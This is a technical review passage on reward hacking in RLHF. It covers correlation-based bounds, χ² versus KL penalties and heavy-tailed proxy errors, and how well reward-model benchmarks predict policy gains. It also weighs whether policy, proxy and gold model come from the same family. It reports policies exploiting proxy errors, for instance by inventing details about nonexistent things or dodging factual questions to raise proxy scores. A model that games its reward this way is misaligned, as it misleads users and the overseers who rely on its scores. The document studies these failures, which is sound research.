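*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from correlation instead of squared error. It defines a proxy as a reward function that correlates positively with the true reward over the reference policy's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. This is a stricter test than whether the true reward has fallen from its peak. In the rare-error example, best-of-32 is well past the peak but still better than the reference policy, so only a larger n, such as 100, would count as reward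 hacking.

A positive correlation between proxy and gold scores offers little protection against this decline, though it is a reasonable requirement and most trained reward models probably meet it on ordinary responses. If the bad responses in the example have a proxy score of 4, the correlation over all responses is still 0.60. With that correlation, the normal model predicts a gain of 1.5 standard deviations at n = 100, but the gold score actually falls by more than 1.

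Laidlaw and colleagues proved how much a given correlation r guarantees. With both gains in standard deviations:

gold gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of π/π_ref − 1 over responses from the optimized policy, where π/π_ref is how many times more likely a response has become. The bound comes from splitting the standardized proxy score into r times the gold score plus an error that is uncorrelated with the gold score and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, optimization can raise the average error by at most √((1 − r²) χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the gold score.

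For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or 4.3 for n = 10 and 49 for n = 100. If the proxy scores are normally distributed, the bound guarantees an improvement only up to n = 21 for r = 0.8 and n = 3 for r = 0.4. Jinnai and colleagues measured correlations of at most 0.40 between public reward models and their gold model. Researchers usually test larger n, so gains there depend on the proxy's errors being less harmful than the worst case that the correlation allows.

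The theorem suggests penalizing χ² in RLHF instead of the KL divergence. A response that becomes 1,000 times as likely adds 6.9 to the average that defines the KL divergence but 999 to the one that defines χ², so a χ² penalty is much harsher on responses that the reference policy almost never writes. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as gold:

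| Training | Median gold score | Standard deviation over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse. The difference between their results is smaller than the variation between seeds under the KL penalty, and each result uses the penalty strength that gave the best gold score. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for using a penalty but weak evidence for choosing χ² over KL. The team didn't train a policy directly on the gold model for comparison because they found that enough optimization could exploit the gold model too.

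### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no KL divergence and hardly any improvement in true quality.

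Suppose the chance that a reference response has an error above t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. A policy that writes such responses once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises its average proxy score by at least 1 point. Its KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats, less than a tenth of best-of-2's. The other 99.9% of its responses are no better than before. Getting the same increase from rarer and larger errors would require even less KL divergence. If the chance of an error above t fell as e^(−t), the same increase would require a KL divergence of about 1 nat however large t was. A χ² penalty would stop the policy in the heavy-tailed example because the policy's χ² divergence is about 1,000.

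If the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the gold score, weakening the KL penalty keeps raising the gold score. The ideal policy under a penalty of strength β weights each response's original probability by e^(proxy score/β), which equals e^(gold score/β) × e^(error/β). Because of that independence, the error factor doesn't change the distribution of gold scores, so the gold score rises as if the policy were optimizing it directly.

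Light tails are not enough without independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the gold scores are standard normal and the proxy is exact, except for mediocre responses with gold scores between −1 and 1. For those, it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise averages zero at every gold score, yet the average gold score is 0.74 among responses with a proxy score above 1 and only 0.32 among those above 4, because nearly all of the highest proxy scores go to mediocre responses. (The paper says that the average approaches 0 as the threshold rises further. It actually approaches 1, but it still doesn't grow without limit.)

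Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of two public reward models have heavy tails. The scores that Starling 7B gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, as did those of a 1.4B OpenAssistant model on random text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. The team also searched for text that Starling would score unusually highly, but the text they found was extremely improbable under the chat model. If the chat model were changed to write such text 1% of the time, its average proxy score would rise by only 0.026 points, while its KL divergence from the original model would be 13 nats.

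These results make catastrophic failure unlikely for best-of-n at ordinary values of n, but they are less reassuring for RL. A sample of 16,000 responses provides little information about anything rarer than one in 16,000. Best-of-16,000 is less than 9 nats from the reference policy, while the RL policies that Wang and colleagues trained finished more than 100 nats away.

The assumption that the proxy's errors are independent of quality is the less plausible one. A proxy that favors long answers makes its largest errors on padded ones, so its errors depend on padding, which also affects quality. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall, although they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the public ones they tested.

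## Does agreement with the gold model on fixed pairs predict the gain?

Training a policy against every candidate proxy takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually compare proxies by how often they agree with the gold model, or another trusted standard, on a fixed set of response pairs. This agreement rate works well for identifying bad proxies but is much less useful for choosing among good ones, particularly for RL.

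If proxy and gold scores followed a joint normal distribution, the agreement rate would be enough to predict the best-of-n gain, but similar proxies would be hard to tell apart. At n = 100, raising agreement from 70% to 72% would increase the gold gain only from 1.48 to 1.60 standard deviations, and an agreement rate measured on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The prediction is less reliable for real proxies, because a few errors among the responses they score highest can reverse the gain while barely changing agreement.

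### Similar accuracy, different policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts the gain. They trained ten reward models on about 105,000 comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as gold once, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings from only ten models. They optimized the policy, Llama 3 8B Instruct, with best-of-1,280 and with PPO without a KL penalty.

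Gold models differ in scale, so the team compared each gain with what the gold model itself would have achieved under the same settings:

gain ratio = (gold gain from optimizing the proxy) / (gold gain from optimizing the gold model)

If optimizing against the gold model raises the gold score by 2.0 and optimizing against the proxy raises it by 1.5, the gain ratio is 0.75. Wen and colleagues then checked whether proxies with higher accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of response pairs, also had higher gain ratios.

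| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation between accuracy and gain ratio | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The reciprocal rank is 1 if the most accurate proxy produced the best policy, 1/2 if it produced the second best, and so on. Picking one of nine proxies at random would give an average of 0.31. Choosing a proxy by accuracy is therefore clearly better than chance, but it often fails to pick the best one.

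This design probably makes accuracy look like a better predictor of gain than it is. The proxies differed mainly in how many labels were wrong, and more wrong labels should lower both accuracy and gain. When the team instead trained reward models on growing portions of one dataset, accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well, possibly because the models were so similar.

The PPO results are also noisy. When Wen and colleagues varied the KL penalty, raising it from 0 to 0.05 increased the Spearman correlation from 0.48 to 0.67 but lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.52 to 0.40. Accuracy therefore became a better guide to the order of the whole set of proxies but a worse one for identifying the best one. Part of the change may be noise, because the same proxies without a penalty had given a correlation of 0.61 in the main experiment.

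Accuracy also did not predict when overoptimization would occur. Gold scores hardly fell as n increased when the gold model was trained on clean labels, but they fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when it was trained with 15% of labels flipped. This included proxies about as accurate as some in the clean-label setting.

### Which test pairs predict best?

Wen and colleagues sorted responses by gold score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive pairs matched a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO. The team's explanation is that PPO moves the policy further, so the policy soon produces mostly responses that the gold model scores highly, and the proxy has to rank those correctly.

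The correlation also depended on the type of prompt. For best-of-n on mathematics, the gain ratio had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts and 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on other kinds of prompt. Under PPO, the correlation was only 0.15 even for accuracy on mathematics prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO because training on each kind changes the same weights.

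Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed total number of responses, using more responses per prompt was generally better than using more prompts. This advantage mostly disappeared for PPO when the team simulated noisy annotators and fixed the number of comparisons.

Kim and colleagues found that the design of the test set can matter far more than this. They evaluated 14 public reward models on mathematics problems with 16 test designs and compared the results with γ, their measure of overoptimization under best-of-n. The table shows the R² between test score and γ for seven designs and one of their two policies, with final-answer correctness as the gold reward.

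| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | What counts as success | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | Correct one scores higher | 0.03 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | Correct one scores higher | 0.18 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from Qwen1.5-7B | Correct one scores higher | 0.68 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | Correct one scores higher | 0.82 |
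| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from random models | Correct one beats all three | 0.92 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Share of the nine pairs ranked correctly | 0.89 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | All nine pairs ranked correctly | 0.94 |

Across all 16 designs and both policies, R² ranged from 0.01 to 0.94. The least predictive design is the one RewardBench used for mathematics. Its human solutions are short, averaging 219 tokens, while its GPT-4 solutions tend to be wordy, so a reward model can pass by favoring short answers.

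Choosing a reward model by its accuracy on the RewardBench design can mean picking the worse one for best-of-64. One of the OpenAssistant models scored 95% on that design, but only 20% once GPT-4o had rewritten the human solutions step by step. Under best-of-64 it led to the lowest accuracy of the 14 models, 26%. ReasonEval, a reward model that scores individual steps, got only 15% on the RewardBench design but reached 37% under best-of-64.

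Varying the sources of the solutions helped more than varying their style. When GPT-4o wrote all the solutions and restyled each in three ways, the nine-pair test had an R² of only 0.41. Restyled versions of one solution tend to contain the same reasoning and mistake, so they test the reward model on fewer kinds of error.

Kim and colleagues also report that the designs that best tracked γ were not those that best tracked PPO results. One design had an R² of almost 0.9 for γ but 0.74 for PPO, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO. They see this as an instance of Goodhart's law and warn against tuning a benchmark to match γ as closely as possible. Their explanation is that requiring every pair to be correct rewards strict ranking, which suits best-of-n, whereas PPO benefits more from a stable training signal.

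The warning is sensible, but these PPO results are weak evidence for it. With ten reward models, an R² of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.93, which includes 0.83. The PPO policies also differed little in accuracy, from 26.0% to 30.2% for one policy and from 25.2% to 29.4% for the other. An accuracy near 28% on 500 problems has a standard error of 2 points. Best-of-64 accuracy varied much more, from 26% to 56%, so its results are easier to predict.

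The same approach worked for code, where a test with three correct and three incorrect responses from various models predicted best-of-16 results better than two existing benchmarks did. For safety prompts, the linear relationship was not statistically significant, although the Spearman correlation exceeded 0.6. These tests included only nine reward models, so the finding that a varied test set helps outside mathematics is tentative.

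### Why an accurate proxy can be slow to train with

A proxy that ranks every pair correctly is optimal for best-of-n because it picks the response with the highest gold score in the sample. The size of the differences between its scores does not matter there, but in RL it determines how strongly each update changes the policy.

Suppose a policy gives a poor, fair or excellent answer to a prompt. A flat proxy ranks all three pairs correctly but gives the answers nearly equal scores. A steep proxy wrongly scores the poor answer above the fair one, but scores the excellent answer much higher than either.

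| Answer | Probability | Gold score | Flat proxy | Steep proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 10% | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Fair | 60% | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| Poor | 30% | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.1 |

The reference policy's average gold score is 0.40. Best-of-4 raises it to 0.67 with the flat proxy but only to 0.41 with the steep one, because when none of the four answers is excellent, the steep proxy picks a poor answer over a fair one.

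RL reverses the order, at least at first. Take the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable parameter per answer and no KL penalty. If p is an answer's probability, r its proxy score and g its gold score, the average gold score initially rises at a rate of:

Σ p² × (r − average r) × (g − average g)

This is 0.00043 for the flat proxy and 0.00162 for the steep one, so training starts nearly four times as fast with the steep proxy, even though it is less accurate.

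Multiplying the flat proxy's scores by 50 would fix the problem in this example, because it would widen the gaps without changing the ranking. Rescaling is less effective if most of the spread in a proxy's scores comes from answers the policy almost never gives. The scores may then vary widely on a benchmark but be nearly identical on the policy's own answers. The relevant quantity is therefore the variance of the proxy's scores over the policy's own responses to the same prompt, after putting all proxies on a common scale.

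*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves a general version of this result. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The bound applies to the gold score as well as the proxy score, however accurate the proxy is. Because the variance depends on the policy, the better proxy for one policy can be the worse one for another.

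The accompanying experiment used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as gold and a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The team trained five gold-labelled proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. They also built a perfectly accurate but flat proxy by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order. These are the results for three of the proxies and the gold model:

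| Reward model | Score variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy trained on other models' responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Flat version of the gold model | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the flat proxy raised the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one proxy even outperformed training directly on the gold model. After the first pass, the gold gain correlated at 0.83 with score variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

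These correlations come from a few reward models, including one that the team built to be accurate and flat. They show that accuracy can fail to predict the gain, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens with ordinary proxies. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, because gold scores level off sooner with an inaccurate proxy and may then fall. In a separate test of four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised the proxy score the most, but that model was inaccurate and did not produce the highest gold score.

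The middle columns of the table also suggest that the choice of test pairs matters. A benchmark made from other models' responses would favor the proxy with 76% accuracy, although the proxy with 63% is better at judging the policy's responses. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own responses. The difference may come from how the two teams made their proxies. Wen and colleagues mostly varied label noise, and more noise should reduce accuracy on every kind of response, whereas proxies trained on different kinds of response can each be good at judging the kind they were trained on.

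### When the proxy and policy have different bases

Malik and colleagues found a weaker link between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results, partly because some of their proxies were built on a different base model from the policy. They ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each time from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. They measured each policy's average score on nine standard tasks, and the starting policy scored 54.1. In most RewardBench 2 categories, a reward model has to pick the best of four responses, so random guessing would score about 25%.

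| Base model of the proxy | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

(The best-of-16 and PPO columns cover different tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.)

The proxy in the first row had the highest RewardBench 2 score of the 17 and gave the best results under best-of-16. But under PPO it barely improved on the starting policy, while a proxy that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark raised the policy's score by 6 points. The two other proxies built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did almost as badly, with PPO scores of 55.8 and 56.4. Yet the two bases, Tulu and Llama Instruct, come from the same pretrained Llama model.

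The training prompts mattered too, though less. Two proxies had the same base as the policy but were trained only on a dataset whose prompts differed from those in PPO training. Their policies scored 57.0 and 58.5, compared with 59.5 to 60.7 for the nine good proxies that matched in both base and prompts.

Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty and saw the same gap, so the original KL setting probably doesn't explain it. They recommend that developers apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself. They tested only three proxies with a different base, all built from the same model, so the size of the effect could be quite different for other pairs of models.

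### Judges that reason before answering

Raychev and colleagues compared two kinds of proxy judge that write their verdicts as text. One kind reasons before choosing between two stories, and the other answers immediately. Both learned from the same gold judge's labels, and the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size tested.

The team then used the judges to train policies with online DPO. At each step, the current policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge chose one, and the update made that story more likely relative to the other. The gold judge compared stories from different stages of training, and the team converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. A lead of 400 points means 10 to 1 odds that the gold judge prefers the higher-rated policy's story.

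Judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. In the table, a positive gap favors these judges.

| Policy size | Judge size | Gap in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
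| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average gap is 126 points, so the gold judge would choose the better policy's story about 67% of the time. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60.

More training made a reasoning judge more accurate, but it did not always lead to a better policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B judge at several points during its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the final version, which had 82.3%.

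Part of the explanation may be that some errors harm the policy more than others. If a judge reverses a pair, the DPO update pushes the policy in the wrong direction, and the size and direction of that push depend on the pair. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore change a policy in very different ways. The judge also influences which pairs the policy learns from. It judges each pair in both orders, and the trainer discards the pair if the two verdicts cancel out. Raychev and colleagues did not have the data to measure either effect.

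The experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself makes a judge worse for training, because the reasoning judges learned through RL while the others learned by imitating the correct verdicts. The gold judge may also share preferences with the judges that answer immediately, since it answers immediately too and belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the proxies. A small check with another judge was inconclusive.

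The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they reflect only the sampling of comparisons, and each setting has a single training run for each kind of judge. Ratings can also change sharply over a few steps; in a separate comparison, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge rose from 414 to 542 points in ten steps. A run's peak rating is therefore partly luck, although averaging each run's five best ratings gave the same result in seven of the eight settings.

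### Rejecting bad proxies and choosing among good ones

Much of the disagreement about whether accuracy is useful comes from the range of proxies that each study includes. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results across 113 reward models of very different quality. If the benchmark scores were only a third as spread out, with the same slope and scatter around it, the correlation would be about 0.5. The benchmark would be just as precise, but the differences between models would be smaller.

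Their PPO results show the same effect more strongly. Across the 12 proxies that matched the policy in base model and prompts, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.88. Without three deliberately bad proxies trained on flipped labels, it is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with only nine proxies. Those nine produced policies that scored within 1.2 points of one another, although the proxies' benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. In this set-up, a proxy therefore had to be reasonably good, but a higher benchmark score beyond that made no measurable difference to the policy.

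Other benchmarks predicted PPO results no better. Malik and colleagues also scored these proxies on the original RewardBench, on RM-Bench and on the two parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations, a 2024 benchmark by Frick and colleagues. One part uses human preferences from the website Chatbot Arena, and the other uses questions with checkable answers. Across the nine good proxies, the correlations between these benchmark scores and PPO results range from −0.44 to 0.12.

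Across the same nine proxies, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.72 with best-of-16 results, but this falls to 0.35 without the proxy that scored lowest on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues generated the best-of-16 responses with a fairly weak policy because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that the choice of response made less difference, and results on one task no longer predicted results on another. A high correlation measured with a weak policy may therefore not hold for a strong one.

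Accuracy gains are most informative when they are large. Training raised the accuracy of Raychev and colleagues' 4B reasoning judge from 60% to about 83%, and the peak rating of its policy rose from 542 to 803. The reversals occurred between judges that were already accurate, such as the 79.2% and 82.3% versions.

A sensible procedure is to eliminate weak proxies using fixed pairs, then test the rest in the way they will be used. For best-of-n, anyone with a gold model can calculate the whole gain curve by scoring a stored set of responses, so there is little reason to rely on pairs. For RL, the remaining proxies need training runs with the intended policy. Very short runs could be misleading, because they favor proxies with widely spread scores and may end before an inaccurate proxy starts to do harm.

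## Does it matter whether policy, proxy and gold model share a family?

Language models share a family if they descend from one pretrained model or from one developer's closely related series, such as Qwen or Llama. Malik and colleagues found that PPO worked better when the proxy and policy had the same base model, which gives developers some reason to take both from one family. But related models may make the same mistakes, so evaluators have reason to be wary of a shared family.

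The risk depends on which of the three models are related. A proxy related to the policy may overrate the policy's writing or have weaknesses that the policy exploits unusually easily. A gold model related to the proxy may share the proxy's mistakes, so the gap between their scores would understate the proxy's errors. A gold model related to the policy may overrate the policy's responses regardless of the proxy. Most studies test only one of these relations, and their findings may not apply to the other two.

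### Errors that the proxy and gold model share

The proxy and gold models may share some of their error, and the shared part cancels when researchers subtract one score from the other. Suppose both models add 0.5 standard deviations to the score of any response with bullet points, and the policy learns to use them everywhere but changes nothing else. Both average scores rise by 0.5, so the gap between the two gains is zero, although the responses are no better.

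Collecting more scores from the same models can't reveal this, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Adding any quantity to the true quality of each response and subtracting it from every evaluator's error leaves all the scores unchanged. If bullet points were worth 0.5, the data would look the same as when both models overrate them. Telling these cases apart takes outside evidence, such as human ratings or questions with known answers.

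Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for those with the same architecture. However, accurate models tended to make the same errors even when their companies and architectures differed. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine language-model judges on a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

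Choosing a gold model from another family should therefore reduce shared errors but won't eliminate them. These studies used questions with a correct answer, so they don't show how large reward models' shared errors are on open-ended responses.

### Policy and proxy

Wang and colleagues designed their October 2026 study to test whether it matters if the policy and proxy share a family. They built policies and proxies from each of three pretrained models, Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 1B. The reference policy from each family wrote two responses to each training prompt. Two gold models, one built on Qwen3 8B and the other on Llama 3.1 8B, scored all six responses, and the team turned the scores into preference labels. They trained every proxy on this shared pool, so no proxy trained on more responses from its own family than from either of the others.

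The team also matched the proxies' accuracy, because otherwise a Qwen policy might seem to benefit from a related proxy when it was benefiting from a more accurate one. With 20,000 training pairs each, the Qwen proxies ordered 86.6% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 79.7% for Llama and 78.6% for OLMo. Cutting the Qwen training set to 3,000 pairs lowered accuracy to 79.5%. For RL, the team used one Qwen and one Llama proxy that were both 79.8% accurate. This control is imperfect because the matched proxies learned from different amounts of data and could still make different errors.

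Proxies favored their own family. Under best-of-64, they scored responses from that family 0.11 standard deviations higher, relative to the gold score, than unrelated proxies did (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.14). This was partly because each proxy overrated text to which its own base model assigned high probability. After the team controlled for the gold score, the bonus was 0.11 for Llama but −0.05 for OLMo, so it was not universal.

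A constant bonus raises all of a policy's scores equally, including those from before optimization, so it changes neither which response best-of-n selects nor the measured gain. It would matter if a developer used the proxy to compare policies from different families, or to choose among responses from several families.

If a policy could exploit a related proxy more easily, the capture index (the share of the proxy gain without a matching gold gain) would be higher for related pairs. These are the results for the four pairings that the team tested with RL:

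| Policy | Proxy | Best-of-n at 4 nats | RL at 4 nats | RL after 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

Under RL at 4 nats, the index averaged 0.155 for both the two related pairings and the two mixed ones. It was 0.28 higher with the Qwen proxy than with the Llama proxy under either policy, and 0.31 higher for the Llama policy than for the Qwen policy with either proxy. The differences therefore came from the individual models, not from whether they were related.

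The estimated effect of a shared family under RL is 0.002, with a confidence interval of −0.100 to 0.101. Under best-of-n it is −0.030 (−0.052 to −0.008), a slight advantage for related pairs. The difference between the two estimates, 0.032 (−0.072 to 0.131), measures whether learning makes a related proxy easier to exploit. Its interval rules out a large effect but not a moderate one, since an effect of 0.13 would be nearly a third of an index of 0.41.

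The related pairings did not stand out at the end of training either, when the capture index ranged from 0.41 to 0.66. In one run with a Qwen policy and proxy, the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. The index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600 because the proxy score kept climbing. Across all the runs in the table, the final gold score was at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

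The amount of proxy training data mattered far more than family. Under best-of-64, the average capture index over all nine policy-proxy pairings was 0.42 with 5,000 training pairs, 0.25 with 20,000 and 0.17 with 80,000. The difference between related and unrelated pairings never exceeded 0.027. But the gold model labelled the proxies' training data, so the test probably exaggerates the benefit of extra data.

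The RL result also rests on one proxy per family, and the confidence intervals don't cover how it might change if another proxy were trained the same way. All the policies and proxies had between 1 and 2 billion parameters. A larger policy might be better at finding weaknesses that it shares with its proxy, so the result may not hold for the larger models that developers deploy.

These findings don't contradict those of Malik and colleagues, although the two studies seem to disagree about whether a shared base matters. The mismatched proxies in Malik and colleagues' study came from the same pretrained Llama model as the policy, so Wang and colleagues would have counted them as related to it. The important difference in that study may have been the training after pretraining. Malik and colleagues also measured a different outcome, the policies' performance on standard tasks, whereas the capture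 index measures only a share of the proxy gain.

### Opposite failures from equally accurate proxies

The proxies were not interchangeable, even though their accuracy matched. Wang and colleagues asked the reference policies and the final RL policies about roughly 300 things that don't exist, such as studies, laws and novels, and also asked them 300 ordinary factual questions. The first two rows show the reference policies.

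| Policy | Proxy | Invented details about nonexistent things | Factual questions left unanswered | Factual questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama | None | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Policies trained against the Qwen proxy answered almost every question, even those that had no answer. Policies trained against the Llama proxy mostly stopped answering factual questions and typically explained how to look the answer up instead. Which failure occurred depended on the proxy, and a shared family did not prevent either one.

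The proxy scores explain part of this. On the reference policies' responses, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above admissions of uncertainty. The Llama proxy scored the two about the same on the Qwen reference policy's responses, and after RL it scored invention 0.47 to 0.59 lower. But on the Llama reference policy's responses, the Llama proxy scored invention 0.56 higher, and training against it still made that policy invent much less. The proxy may have scored explanations of how to find an answer higher than either alternative.

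RL barely changed how often the policies adopted a wrong answer that the user had suggested, so optimization did not make every flaw worse. Both proxies gave about the same score whether or not a response adopted the wrong answer, while the gold models scored responses that did 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. The policies' behavior is consistent with the idea that a policy learns what raises its proxy score, since neither proxy gave a higher score for agreeing with the user.

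The experiment used only one proxy per family, so it can't show that Qwen proxies in general encourage invention or that Llama proxies encourage evasion. The smaller Qwen training set is another possible cause of the difference. The experiment does show that two proxies with the same accuracy and similar capture indices can produce very different policies. The ordinary test prompts rarely included questions without an answer, so average gold scores would have barely reflected either failure.

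### Proxy and gold model

Wang and colleagues' design allows a limited comparison of related and unrelated gold models, although this was not their central test. The Qwen and Llama proxies each had one gold model from the same family and one from a different family. Each proxy's correlations with the two gold models differed by at most 0.03, so a shared family made little difference. But Wang and colleagues trained the proxies on the average of both gold models' scores, which would tend to make the proxies' scores agree with both.

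The two gold models were also related through their training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that they trained the whole series on the same 26 million curated comparisons. Comparing a Qwen-based gold model with a Llama-based one can therefore reveal errors that come from the pretrained model, but not those that come from the shared comparisons. This problem is common among public reward models. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

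*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a shared base could matter. It extended the earlier one-word test of ten public reward models to 54 questions like the one about the greatest thing ever. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while Gemma-based models gave them to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". On average, the ten highest-scoring words included five about relationships and none about achievement for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement for the Llama-based models.

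The same difference was already present in the pretrained language models. To measure it, the team turned around the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which gives the reward that would change one model into another:

reward = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a constant

They calculated this for a change from Gemma to Llama, giving more weight to words the models were likely to use. "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of differently sized Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

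Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical comparisons and settings. The gap between them narrowed early in training, but with 77,000 comparisons it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and that amount still did not close the gap between a Qwen-based model and the other two. Two public reward models trained with a different method still differed greatly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

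Suppose a Llama-based proxy pushes a policy towards answers about freedom. A Llama-based gold model would probably score part of the change as improvement, while a Gemma-based one might score it as proxy error. Neither score is clearly right, because the difference is about values rather than facts. Wang and colleagues trained most of their proxies on fewer than 100,000 comparisons, so the proxies probably kept some preferences from their base models.

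This evidence is indirect because Christian and colleagues scored mostly one-word answers and did not optimize a policy against their reward models. A direct test would hold the policy and proxy fixed and compare gold models that had the same training data and accuracy but different base models. It would also need human ratings or checkable answers, because a smaller gap under the related gold model could mean either that it shared the proxy's errors or that the unrelated gold model made more errors of its own.

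### Policy and gold model

A gold model that favors the policy's family can distort a test even if the proxy is unrelated to both. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) tested for such favoritism with language-model judges from four families. Each judge compared responses from all the families, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. The judges evaluated responses from other models in their own family, but never their own responses.

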